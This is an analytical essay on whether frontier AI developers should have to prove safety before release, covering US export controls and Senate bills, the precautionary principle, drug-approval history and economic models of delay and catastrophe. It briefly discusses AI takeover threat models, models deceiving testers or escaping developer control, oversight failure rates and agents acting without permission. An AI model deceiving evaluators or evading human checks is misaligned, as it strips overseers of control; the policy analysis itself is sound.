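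The administration already had export controls, so it did not need a permit scheme. Within days of the order, it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wrote that the controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models out of public access, and called the result an emerging system of "de facto licensing". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Ball works, reached almost the same conclusion from the other side of politics. It added that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT 5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request.

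These measures belong in the lower right-hand corner of the table. The order's wording was very mild, but officials still took a leading product off the market. The restriction did not last, since the public could use a newer Fable model by November, but it had few of the safeguards of a proper permit system. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its review framework in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

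This is awkward for the administration and also for critics of licensing, who oppose a statute partly because it would give officials too much discretion. Anthropic faced that discretion without a statute. A law that listed the evidence a developer needed and let it appeal might have left officials less free to act on a sudden fear, but only if Congress had also limited their older powers. Otherwise, developers would face both the licensing law and those powers.

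### The argument in Congress over who decides

The disputes in Congress have been more about who would judge the proof than about how much to demand. In early September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, and Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risks. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported for Reuters that developers would owe a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophe. The government could block the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court.

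Three days later, a second Reuters report by Rozen, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), added that the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. Because the secretary could demand evidence, this version went some way towards an affirmative requirement, though its wording was as mild as SB 1047's final text. Its effect would have depended almost entirely on the secretary, who could merely require paperwork describing a company's precautions, or could treat every gap in the evidence as a failure of care and hold up any frontier model, at least until a court intervened.

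The senators also disagreed about who should do the testing. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to check whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September and that the committee would not act before the November election. Trump had already suggested that he would not sign new rules.

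On the same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to follow safety plans, give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release, and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security were in immediate danger. Warner's co-sponsor Brian Schatz argued that companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" could not be trusted to regulate themselves. Selling the models gives these companies a reason to be less cautious than they should be, even though reviewers have reasons to be too cautious.

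Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He said that he would prefer a role for "independent judges" and that a federal law should also deal with the patchwork of state rules. He did not argue that developers could not meet the board's standards, so his complaint concerned application rather than wording.

Judges would avoid some of the pressures on a safety board. They are not expected to prevent every accident, and those with lifetime appointments have less to fear from the president or from an industry that is losing jobs. But judges cannot test a model themselves, so they would have to rely on experts from the government and the company. The outcome would depend heavily on which side had the burden of proof. Anthropic's leaked draft places it on the government, so uncertainty would favour release.

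Judges do not always soften a rule, as the Delaney Clause rulings showed. Moving decisions to a court makes the wording of the rule matter more, which protects developers if the wording is moderate and hurts them if it is strict.

### Deadlines, appeals and published criteria

A deadline helps only if something happens when officials miss it. If a chemical company can go ahead when an agency hasn't responded within 90 days, the agency has a reason to hurry, but an overloaded one will let through the most difficult cases. Approving AI models this way would be reckless when a model might help someone make a pandemic virus. If silence means refusal, the agency can keep the applicant waiting without consequence. A legislature could instead require an agency that missed its deadline to explain to a judge what evidence it still needed, and let the judge set a final date. Warner's 45 days, as Roll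 Call describes them, are a period of access before release rather than a deadline for a verdict. If the board could also stop a release, the bill would need to specify what happens if the board hasn't decided when the 45 days end.

An appeal does little for an applicant if the court can only send the application back to the officials who ignored it, as Pioneer found. Appeals work better when officials must give written reasons and the court can order an approval if it finds those reasons inadequate. They also need to be quick. The WTO panel took three years over the crop dispute, long enough for several generations of frontier models.

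Published criteria are the most useful way to tell a strict regulator from a hostile one. An outsider can compare a reactor design's core damage estimate with the NRC's benchmark, and question the agency if it rejects a design that easily meets it. No outsider could do that with the unpublished 2026 framework. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House, would address part of the problem. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, a July 2026 document from Trahan's office, describes a new under secretary of commerce with "narrow" power to make rules after public comment. The official would have 180 days to work on each of three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and a licensing system for the private organisations that would verify them.

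That scheme licenses the organisations that do the checking, which spreads the reviewing beyond one government office. But the government would still have to write the rules and supervise the checkers. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on LessWrong, doubts that the Commerce Department has the people to do it. It describes the department's existing AI testing centre as sidelined and short of money and talent, and notes that two of its senior figures had recently left. The EPA had decades of experience with chemicals and still missed most of its deadlines. A new AI office with too few qualified reviewers would probably miss its deadlines too, and if developers needed its approval, they would have to wait.

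## Benefits lost to delay, and who should bear the burden of proof

While a developer waits for approval, its customers go without the product's benefits. Critics consider this the main drawback of an affirmative safety requirement. Supporters think the delay is justified when nobody knows how dangerous the product is. Lawyers and economists were debating the same tradeoff for drugs, pesticides and nuclear power long before anyone proposed such a requirement for AI.

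### Precaution and permissionless innovation

The precautionary principle holds that governments may restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. In its weak form, it holds only that uncertainty does not justify inaction. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), gives the example of the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not postpone cost-effective measures just because scientists lack full certainty. Sunstein accepts this weak form, since people buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire.

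The strong form of the precautionary principle also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity. A group of scientists and environmentalists adopted this version in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. Some other versions would stop an activity until its proponents show that it poses "no appreciable risk". An affirmative safety requirement for AI is a strong precaution because missing evidence counts against the developer, but lawmakers can still set the accepted risk well above zero.

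The best-known advocate of the opposite default is Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He argues for permissionless innovation, the view that people should be free to try new technologies without first getting permission. In a 2025 interview, R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, he calls the precautionary alternative "mother, may I." He thinks societies adapt to new tools by using them, and that lawmakers who plan around the worst case never find out what the best case would have been. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) compares the two defaults to a red light and a green light, and accepts that there are many hybrids between them.

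According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Thierer would by default let experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use targeted laws against particular abuses. So he and the advocates of precaution agree that some threats justify acting early, but they disagree about how much evidence is needed and who has to provide it.

### The objection that precaution forbids everything

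Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. Regulation carries risks too, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids regulating as well as not regulating. A government that bans nuclear power because of the chance of a meltdown may burn more coal. Long drug trials protect people from bad drugs but also keep good ones from patients who need them.

He also describes a plan to cut the legal limit for arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Each year, the stricter limit would have cost more than $200 million and saved between 5 and 112 lives. But the head of the EPA worried that the expense would close some local water systems and leave people to dig private wells, which can contain far more arsenic. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give an answer in such cases only because people consider only one of the dangers.

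Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that Sunstein is attacking a version of the principle that hardly anyone holds. Sunstein's definition calls for regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sachs would apply the principle only when there is credible evidence of a serious threat. The maker would then have to show that the risk is acceptable, and a legislature could let it do so by proving that the benefits outweigh the harms.

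A threshold of this kind removes the paralysis when only one option is above it. If releasing an AI system might plausibly kill millions of people, and holding it back would only mean slower software and some lost profits, the principle clearly favors holding it back. It no longer settles the choice if waiting might also be catastrophic, for instance because the withheld system could have stopped a pandemic or a hostile government might build it first. Officials then have to compare the size and likelihood of the two dangers, as formal models of delay and catastrophe are meant to do.

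The threshold also has to be set at some level, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that the official texts leave open how plausible a threat must be. Sunstein himself writes that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, even though the expected toll is one death. Many AI researchers would put the risk from superintelligence far above 1 in 100,000. Even Ball's improvised figure of 0.01% for a deadly AI takeover is ten times higher.

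### The exchange on the EA Forum

In a 2023 essay on the EA Forum, the campaigner Holly Elmore called for an indefinite global pause on frontier models until developers could proceed safely, and argued that AI companies should bear the burden of proof. She saw delay as part of the appeal. She pointed out that American federal agencies take 3.4 years on average to complete an environmental assessment, and thought a few extra years would be a godsend if AI might cause a catastrophe within five.

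One commenter asked why developers should bear the burden of proof. With nearly every earlier technology, the commenter wrote, society let inventors go ahead and restricted the product only after people had seen the damage, as with DDT, leaded petrol and asbestos. Even American drug law did not require proof of safety until 1938. The commenter also distrusted Elmore's appeals to public opinion, because an international survey had found that majorities in Russia, Italy, India and South Korea thought genetically modified food was unsafe, despite decades of research showing otherwise.

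Others replied that manufacturers already have to show that houses, bridges and children's toys are safe. They added that an AI company knows its system best, so excusing it from producing evidence rewards it for not investigating. The commenter answered that rules for bridges and toys came from long experience of accidents. Another participant thought it bizarre to ask for proof that AI differs from other technologies, and compared it to asking for proof that transporting dragons differs from transporting livestock. The commenter would treat dragons differently, but only because fire and flight are good evidence of danger, and thought most arguments about AI were still abstract.

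The best suggestion in the exchange was to divide the burden of proof. Those who worry about AI would first have to show that the technology in general could be dangerous, and then each company would have to show that its own product was safe. The participant who proposed this thought that surveys had already settled the first stage, and added that nobody should have needed to wait for Hiroshima before asking the makers of nuclear weapons to guard against accidents. The commenter agreed with the division, but thought it favoured approval of particular systems over a general pause.

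That left them disagreeing about whether anyone had yet shown the general danger. The commenter doubted that OpenAI should have to prove GPT-5 safe before releasing it, and OpenAI released it in August 2025 without a catastrophe. That is weak evidence that the release was safe, since even a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe would usually cause none. The commenter wanted to wait until concrete harms became clearer, and by late 2026 some had. In the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, hundreds of AI agents acted without permission, though the harm was far short of extinction.

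The historical argument is also weaker than it looks, because what society has usually done is a poor guide to what would have been best. Society allowed leaded petrol and asbestos first, and many people died or suffered harm before governments acted.

### From sulfanilamide to thalidomide

Drug approval is the longest-running affirmative safety requirement in the United States, and politicians often use it as an analogy for AI regulation. In May 2026, the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* complained that some Trump officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug".

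Congress passed the 1938 law after a company dissolved an antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, in a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. No rule had required the company to test the mixture for safety. Under the new law, a maker had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but could sell it if the FDA did not object within a set time, normally 60 days.

Thalidomide tested that law. In the Cognitive Revolution transcript, Tegmark told Ball that the drug caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. That figure is far too high. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, and the FDA counted 17 in the United States, where it never approved the drug as a sedative or for morning sickness. The FDA did approve thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, with strict precautions against use in pregnancy.

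A German company had been selling thalidomide since 1957, and an American firm applied to sell it in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the evidence thin and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. She asked for more data after a British doctor reported nerve damage in patients. The application was still pending when European doctors linked the drug to birth defects in late 1961, and the American firm withdrew its application the following March.

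Kelsey did not know that thalidomide harmed embryos, but she could block it because the company had failed to show that it was safe. If the FDA had needed to prove the danger first, the drug would probably have reached American pharmacies a year before anyone could have done so. This is a better argument for Tegmark's side than his false figure. However, the law still let the company give American doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for "investigational" use with hardly any supervision, and some of the 17 children were harmed as a result.

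Congress responded to thalidomide in 1962 by giving the FDA control over human trials and ending automatic approval. It also required companies to prove that a drug works, though this requirement had little to do with thalidomide.

### What the 1962 rules cost

The economist Sam Peltzman published the classic estimate of the 1962 amendments' effects in 1973. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments, mainly from the size of the prescription market. His model predicted about 41 a year. Companies had introduced about 40 a year before the amendments and only 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman then used sales patterns to estimate what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients, and how much money patients had previously wasted on useless ones. He concluded that the amendments did consumers as much net harm as a tax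 of 5% to 10% on their drug purchases.

His critics disputed both halves of the calculation. The number of new drugs had already fallen sharply between 1959 and 1962, before the rules could have had much effect, so something else was probably reducing it too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to separate the causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which had tightened its rules less. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain. This suggests that regulation caused a large part of the American fall, but much less than all of it.

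Peltzman's estimate of the waste also depends on doctors noticing when a drug does not work. Other economists doubted that they do, and the FDA's review of older drugs supports that doubt. After 1962 the agency had expert panels reassess drugs approved under the old law. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for decades.

The length of a review matters as well as its strictness. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that the FDA uses to hire more reviewers, and decisions have come much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the quicker access had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even if every drug later withdrawn for safety had been approved because of the faster reviews, the loss would have been at most about 56,000 years of life. The FDA kept the same legal standard,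 so this benefit came from paying for more staff.

### When the FDA is too strict or too lax

Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked a more precise question in a study published in 2019. A drug trial can go wrong by passing a useless drug or by failing a good one, and making one mistake rarer makes the other more common unless the trial enrols more patients. The FDA normally accepts a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. Put simply, a regulator should choose the trial that minimises

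*p* × α × *H* + (1 − *p*) × β × *B*

where *p* is the chance that the drug does not work, α is the chance that a useless drug passes, and *H* is the harm it then does. β is the chance that a working drug fails, and *B* is what patients lose without it.

The researchers estimated the harms from data on how much death and disability each disease causes. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, they found that the FDA should accept a 24% to 28% chance of passing a useless drug, about ten times the usual figure. For prostate cancer, where patients typically live much longer, the best figure was 1.2% to 1.5%, which is stricter than the usual standard. The FDA is therefore too strict or too lenient depending on how much patients lose by waiting. A single level of proof for every AI system would probably also be too strict for some systems and too lenient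 for others.

Parker Rogers studied what happens when the FDA relaxes its review of medical devices. The agency sorts devices into three classes, and only the highest usually needs full premarket approval. In a 2010 industry survey, companies reported spending an average of $94 million to bring a high-risk device to market, including $75 million on stages linked to the FDA. For moderate-risk devices, the figures were $31 million and $24 million. Rogers compared device types that the FDA had moved to a lower class with similar types that it had not. Patent filings and applications for new devices rose by about 200% after a move from the highest class to the middle one. Rates of death and serious injury did not measurably increase, and they fell for some devices moved to a lower class.

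Rogers suggests that lawsuits may explain the fall. Federal approval of a high-risk device protects its maker from many injury claims, and a company that loses this protection has more reason to be careful. This supports Ball's preference for liability over licensing. But the FDA chose which devices to move, and tended to choose ones with a long safety record. The study is good evidence for relaxing the rules on products that regulators already understand, but much weaker evidence for relaxing them on new ones.

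### Ball's alternatives

Ball also raises a problem that none of these studies measures. "Regulation invites path dependency," he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, meaning that early rules lock in the assumptions of the people who write them, and governments seldom revise those rules. His example was memory. An AI system might learn new skills by keeping an enormous record of its past work, which would change little for regulators. Or it might continually rewrite its own internal settings, so that the model in use would no longer be the one a regulator had tested. Nobody knew which method would win, and Ball did not want a law that assumed either.

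The computing thresholds in California's SB 1047 and SB 53 are an example of what he was worried about. Ball expected them to "age really poorly". OpenAI's o1 became much better at science partly by doing more computation when answering a question, and thresholds based on training computation do not count that.

The host, Rob Wiblin, answered that waiting for clarity might mean missing the deadline, and that governments could pass early rules and improve them each year. Ball replied that he would bet his own money on a forecast he was 60% or 70% sure of, but would want more confidence before imposing it on other people. He made an exception for well-defined threats. Mathematicians are practically certain that a large quantum computer could break the codes that protect today's communications, so he thought the government was right to prepare replacements in advance.

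However, lax rules become entrenched too. America's 1976 chemicals law made the EPA prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. Sachs reports that in 35 years the agency restricted only five chemicals already on the market, and that basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 on its list. Companies had little reason to study their own products, since a worrying result could only help the regulator or an injured customer. Congress did not overhaul the law until 2016, after 40 years, about as long as the 38 years that the overly strict Delaney Clause on pesticide residues lasted.

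Instead of licensing, Ball would rely on lawsuits and on standards that develop from experience. For disasters too large for lawsuits to handle, he would regulate the physical steps between a model's answer and the harm. Someone who designs a virus on a computer still has to obtain its genetic material, usually from a company that makes DNA to order, and governments can require those companies to check each order against known pathogens. Ball worked on this policy in the White House. He compares the model to a general-purpose computer. He told Tegmark that a restaurant may use computers to order its ham, but no official regulates those computers as part of food safety.

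Controls on DNA orders could stop an amateur regardless of which AI model they used, even a stolen or downloaded one. They are also easier to apply, because regulators can check an order against a list of dangerous sequences but cannot inspect a model to find out what it will do. However, these controls would not prevent a cyberattack or stop a model from copying itself out of its developer's control, since both need only computers. Ball's alternatives are therefore strongest against biological weapons and weakest against loss of control, the danger that worries Tegmark most.

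### How far the drug record applies to AI

Comparing an AI safety requirement with drug approval would overstate its cost in one important way. Much of the cost that Peltzman measured came from proving that drugs work, and most AI proposals cover only safety. Customers can judge whether a model writes good code. A closer comparison is the 1938 law, which kept thalidomide off the US market while letting companies introduce about 40 new drugs a year. Many AI tests are also quicker than drug trials. A developer can put a million questions to a model in a day, while a drug trial may have to wait for a pregnancy to end or a tumour to grow.

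Other differences make delay more harmful for AI. A new heart drug helps people with heart disease, but a better general-purpose model might help researchers working on hundreds of diseases, as well as lawyers, teachers and engineers. Companies also use each model to help build the next one, so holding one back could slow its successors.

The chance of error is harder to compare between drugs and AI. Isakov and colleagues could calculate the best standard because statisticians know the chance, α, that a trial of a given size will pass a useless drug. Nobody knows α for an AI system that might deceive its testers, and a regulator cannot work out how strict to be by putting a guess into the formula. The harm from a mistake also differs. A bad drug injures people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it, as they did after the thalidomide disaster. An AI system that escaped human control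 could harm people who had never used it, and nobody might be able to withdraw it.

The drug studies suggest that requiring proof before sale can deprive people of large benefits, and lawmakers should take that loss into account, especially where people have no good alternative. But neither Peltzman nor Rogers studied a product that might cause a catastrophe, so their results cannot show that an AI requirement would do more harm than good.

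### Holding back only the most capable systems

Tegmark answers that a requirement aimed at the top of his scale would sacrifice very little of AI's benefit, because he expects AI tools to keep delivering most of it. His examples are AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and helps in the search for drugs, and self-driving cars, which he thinks could soon save more than a million lives a year.

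The loss from holding back a system depends on how much better it is than the best one people may still use. Suppose a new model would help doctors and researchers save 100,000 lives a year, and the best permitted model would help them save 70,000. A two-year hold would then lead to 60,000 more deaths. That is a terrible loss, but it is less than a third of the 200,000 that a critic would get by counting every life the new model would help save. Isakov and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since waiting does less harm when a good treatment already exists.

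But the gap might be much larger than in this example. Tegmark's narrow tools were built for particular jobs, and general models have begun to do things no narrow tool was built for. Ball told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he thought scaled-up versions of existing reasoning models could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. Mathematics saves few lives directly, but the same reasoning ability could matter a great deal in biology. Ball feared that a ban would cover this kind of system.

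Ball's own view of technology, however, implies that fewer benefits would be lost to a short delay. He doubts that AI could take over the world overnight, partly because businesses and governments take so long to install new equipment and change how they work. If he is right about that pace, the benefits of a new model will also arrive slowly, and many hospitals will still be learning to use the last one when the next is ready. They would lose little from a delay of a few months. Research and software would lose more, because people there adopt new models within days.

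Over the 20-year wait that Tegmark would accept, the gap between permitted and possible systems could become enormous. The slow pace of hospitals would no longer matter, since they could have adopted several generations of better tools in that time. A delay that long is justified only if the danger is both large and hard to reduce more quickly. The benefits lost also depend on where officials draw the line. If they set it just above the best models already on sale, companies could keep improving products below it, but people would go without the next generation of models, including any safe ones. A much higher line would block fewer benefits for now, but it would not protect anyone from a dangerous model below it.

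## Irreversible harm as a defence of strict proof

Supporters of strict proof answer the drug studies by arguing that drug regulators can reverse their mistakes, either by withdrawing a bad drug or by approving a good one they had rejected, but a mistake about superintelligence might be permanent. If so, regulators should give that mistake extra weight, and economists have been working out how much since the 1970s.

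### Mistakes that nobody can correct

In the Cognitive Revolution transcript, Tegmark said that people invented fire before fire extinguishers, and cars before seat belts and speed limits. This order worked because each early mistake killed a limited number of people, and others could learn from it. He thinks this approach stops working once a technology is powerful enough, and that nuclear weapons are already past that point. No government would let shops sell hydrogen bombs and write the rules after the first accident. He added that he could not start plutonium research in his own MIT laboratory, however careful he promised to be, partly because he could never pay for the damage.

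Lawsuits fail for the same reason, as Ball accepts. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion disaster. The expected harm to the public is $100 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $500 million. If it cared only about money, it would refuse to spend $1 billion on a precaution that removed the risk.

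Ball has also written that developers can muddle through the problem of alignment, or getting AI systems to share people's goals. The newsletter writer alont accepts this for present systems in *It’s Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, because developers can fix a failure and try again. But muddling through assumes that people can recover from every failure, and a capable enough system might stop them from correcting it. Developers might not recognise such a system until it was too late. The argument therefore supports caution about each new generation of models, including Ball's GPT-7, as well as about superintelligence.

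### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies decisions about developing wild land whose value is uncertain. A government can put off damming a valley, but it cannot get the valley back once it has built the dam. Leaving the valley alone therefore has an extra value if people might learn in the meantime that it is precious, even if the government is not averse to risk. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year.

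The OECD calls this extra value "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It depends on the chance to learn, so if nobody will know more next year, waiting only postpones the benefits.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is reasonable for a valley, which biologists can study undisturbed. For AI, it is the main point in dispute, because Ball says researchers must build a superintelligence, or large parts of one, to find out whether it is safe.

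Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle but accepts much of this argument. In a 2006 law review article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, he proposed that regulators should sometimes pay to keep a choice open until they know more, as investors do when they buy options. He also warned that irreversibility alone is not enough and that the harm must be serious too, since every death is irreversible and so is much of what governments spend on preventing deaths.

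### A two-period model

A simple model shows how large the harm must be to justify waiting. Suppose a company can build a system now or one period later. The system is dangerous with probability *p*, in which case it causes a single loss *L*. Otherwise it yields a benefit *B* in each period it is in use. Waiting gives up one period's benefit, but if the system is dangerous, the company discovers this with probability *d* and does not build it.

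| | System is safe | System is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | Gain 2*B* | Lose *L* |
| Wait one period, then build unless a danger appears | Gain *B* | Lose nothing if the wait reveals the danger, otherwise lose *L* |

Building now is worth 2(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* on average, and waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Waiting is better when

*L*/*B* > (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *d*)

The right-hand side is the bar that the loss must clear, measured in periods of benefit.

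| Chance that the system is dangerous | Bar if waiting always reveals the danger (*d* = 1) | Bar if it does so one time in ten (*d* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 99,990 |
| 1% | 99 | 990 |
| 10% | 9 | 90 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1.1 |

If *d* is zero, no loss is large enough to make waiting better than building now. This is Ball's argument that people must build to learn. But if researchers may build a system and study it on isolated computers while its release is delayed, *d* could be well above zero, so Ball's argument is stronger against a ban on building than against a rule that delays release. The argument would apply to both if the system could escape, because building it would then carry much of the risk.

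Even when waiting teaches nothing, building now may be worse than never building. Never building gains and loses nothing, so it is better than building now when *L*/*B* exceeds 2(1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 198 at a 1% risk. In the two-period model, waiting is the best of the three choices only if *d* is above one half. If the benefits would last for 20 periods, *d* only has to exceed 5%, because a system that passes the wait can then provide benefits for much longer.

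Researchers might also repair a danger that they find. If they always can, every bar in the table falls by exactly one. That hardly matters at a 1% risk. At a 90% risk, if waiting always reveals the danger, then waiting is better whatever the size of the loss. If waiting reveals the danger one time in ten, the bar falls from 1.1 to about 0.1.

### The debaters' own figures

Ball's 0.01% and Tegmark's 90% are estimates for different events. Shapira asked Ball how likely it was that, without further regulation, a catastrophe that might kill half of humanity would happen within ten years. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the Cognitive Revolution podcast, reports that Ball improvised his number because he considers the concept unserious. Tegmark's figure was for losing control of superintelligence, not GPT-7, and people could lose control without half of them dying.

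At Ball's figure, the loss has to be 9,999 times one period's benefit. Suppose going without the system for a year costs the world $1 trillion. The $100 trillion pandemic that Ball described to Tegmark would be only a hundredth of the required loss. But if four billion people died, the loss would be $40 quadrillion at the $10 million per life that economists often use for Americans, or 40,000 times the benefit. Waiting a year would then be better than building now if it had more than about a one in four chance of revealing the danger. At $1 million per life, building now would be better, so Ball's low estimate does not settle the matter even if it is correct.

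At Tegmark's figure, the loss has to exceed only about a ninth of a year's benefit if waiting always reveals the danger, and slightly more than a year's benefit if it does so one time in ten. He based the figure partly on a paper he wrote with three MIT graduate students about "recursive scalable oversight", in which people use weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. In their most optimistic scenario, he said, control failed 92% of the time. That is evidence against one method of control, and somebody may find a better one.

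A regulator unsure whom to believe would end up closer to Tegmark. If it treated both figures as estimates of the same danger and gave Tegmark only a one in ten chance of being right, it would act on a risk of about 9%, and the bar would be about 10.

Ball bases his low estimate on the combination of obstacles an AI would face. In the essay to which alont replied, he wrote that taking over the world would require a great deal of money, the ability to manage unpredictable systems, knowledge that people deliberately hide, and a way past many human checks. He gave no calculation, but if these four obstacles were independent and each stopped an AI nine times in ten, its chance of success would be 0.01%.

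alont replies that people already get past such obstacles. At least eight Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. In 2025, according to alont, nine engineers at the chipmaker TSMC, which Ball had used as his example of hidden knowledge, were caught photographing its confidential designs. These cases show that the individual steps are possible, which Ball need not deny. The obstacles may not be independent, though. An AI that was persuasive and capable enough to raise the money might also be able to steal the secrets and deceive the overseers. If one ability overcame all four, the chance would be much closer to 10% than to 0.01%.

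### Formal models of adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends option value to a whole economy. In its model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that makes output grow faster but may turn out to be disastrous. After a disaster, some sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is greater if the technology has become more capable. Each year without a disaster makes a future disaster seem less likely.

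The model's example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years. The disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology could not give it up. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to start with the least dangerous sectors and take about 40 years to reach them all. One reason for the slow pace is that years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety: 20 of them reduce the estimated risk only from 20% to about 8%.

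When the technology raises growth to 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, the best plan takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman explain that a faster-growing technology does more damage if it goes wrong, while a short delay matters less when output is growing quickly. The result applies only when the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. In that case, critics cannot assume that larger benefits make delay worse.

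Private firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they pay for only part of the damage, much like a company that cannot lose more than it owns. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing adoption, or barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until it seems safe enough. The sector bar would restrict uses rather than models, so it is closer to the EU's AI Act than to Tegmark's licence.

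They also assume, as Arrow and Fisher did, that learning requires only time. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumed instead that harms appear only when people use the technology, and are more likely to appear the more people use it. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, damage of 5 in each, and that the planner values the later period at 90% of the earlier one. If people can stop using it, full adoption is worthwhile up to about a 32% chance of harm. Without the chance to learn, the limit would be 20%. If people cannot stop, full adoption is best only up to about 12%, and at 20% the planner should adopt at half scale.

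Gans's model supports Ball on harms that appear in use and can be reversed. Ball had in mind harms like those of earlier information technology, such as misinformation and job losses, and thought most fears of catastrophe concerned future systems. But when adoption is irreversible, even a planner in the model who learns about harms only through use becomes more cautious.

### Growth against extinction

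In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how large a chance of human extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. In the simpler of his two models, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year it runs. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra consumption. A year of life for an average American is now worth about six times a year's consumption. In this model, it is best to stop the AI when that multiple reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

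How soon it reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people, which economists call risk aversion. With a risk aversion of 1, the AI runs for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, the AI runs for four and a half years, consumption rises by 57%, and the chance of extinction is 4%. If the extinction risk were 2% a year, the stopping point would be 5. Americans are already past that, so nobody should start the AI.

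In the other model, people take a single risk all at once. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting, depending on whether AI also halves the ordinary death rate. In the last two columns, AI makes people infinitely rich.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
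| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

People with a risk aversion of 2 or 3 gain almost nothing from the last few billion dollars, so infinite wealth makes little difference to them. Longer lives make a large difference because the gain and the risk are both measured in years of life.

Ball's 0.01% is below every figure in the table, and Tegmark's estimate is above almost all of them, so their disagreement about AI policy does not depend on their attitudes to wealth. Those attitudes matter for estimates in between. Tegmark told Ball that Amodei had talked about a risk of 15 to 25%. For people with a risk aversion of 2 or 3, that risk is worth taking only if AI also makes them live much longer.

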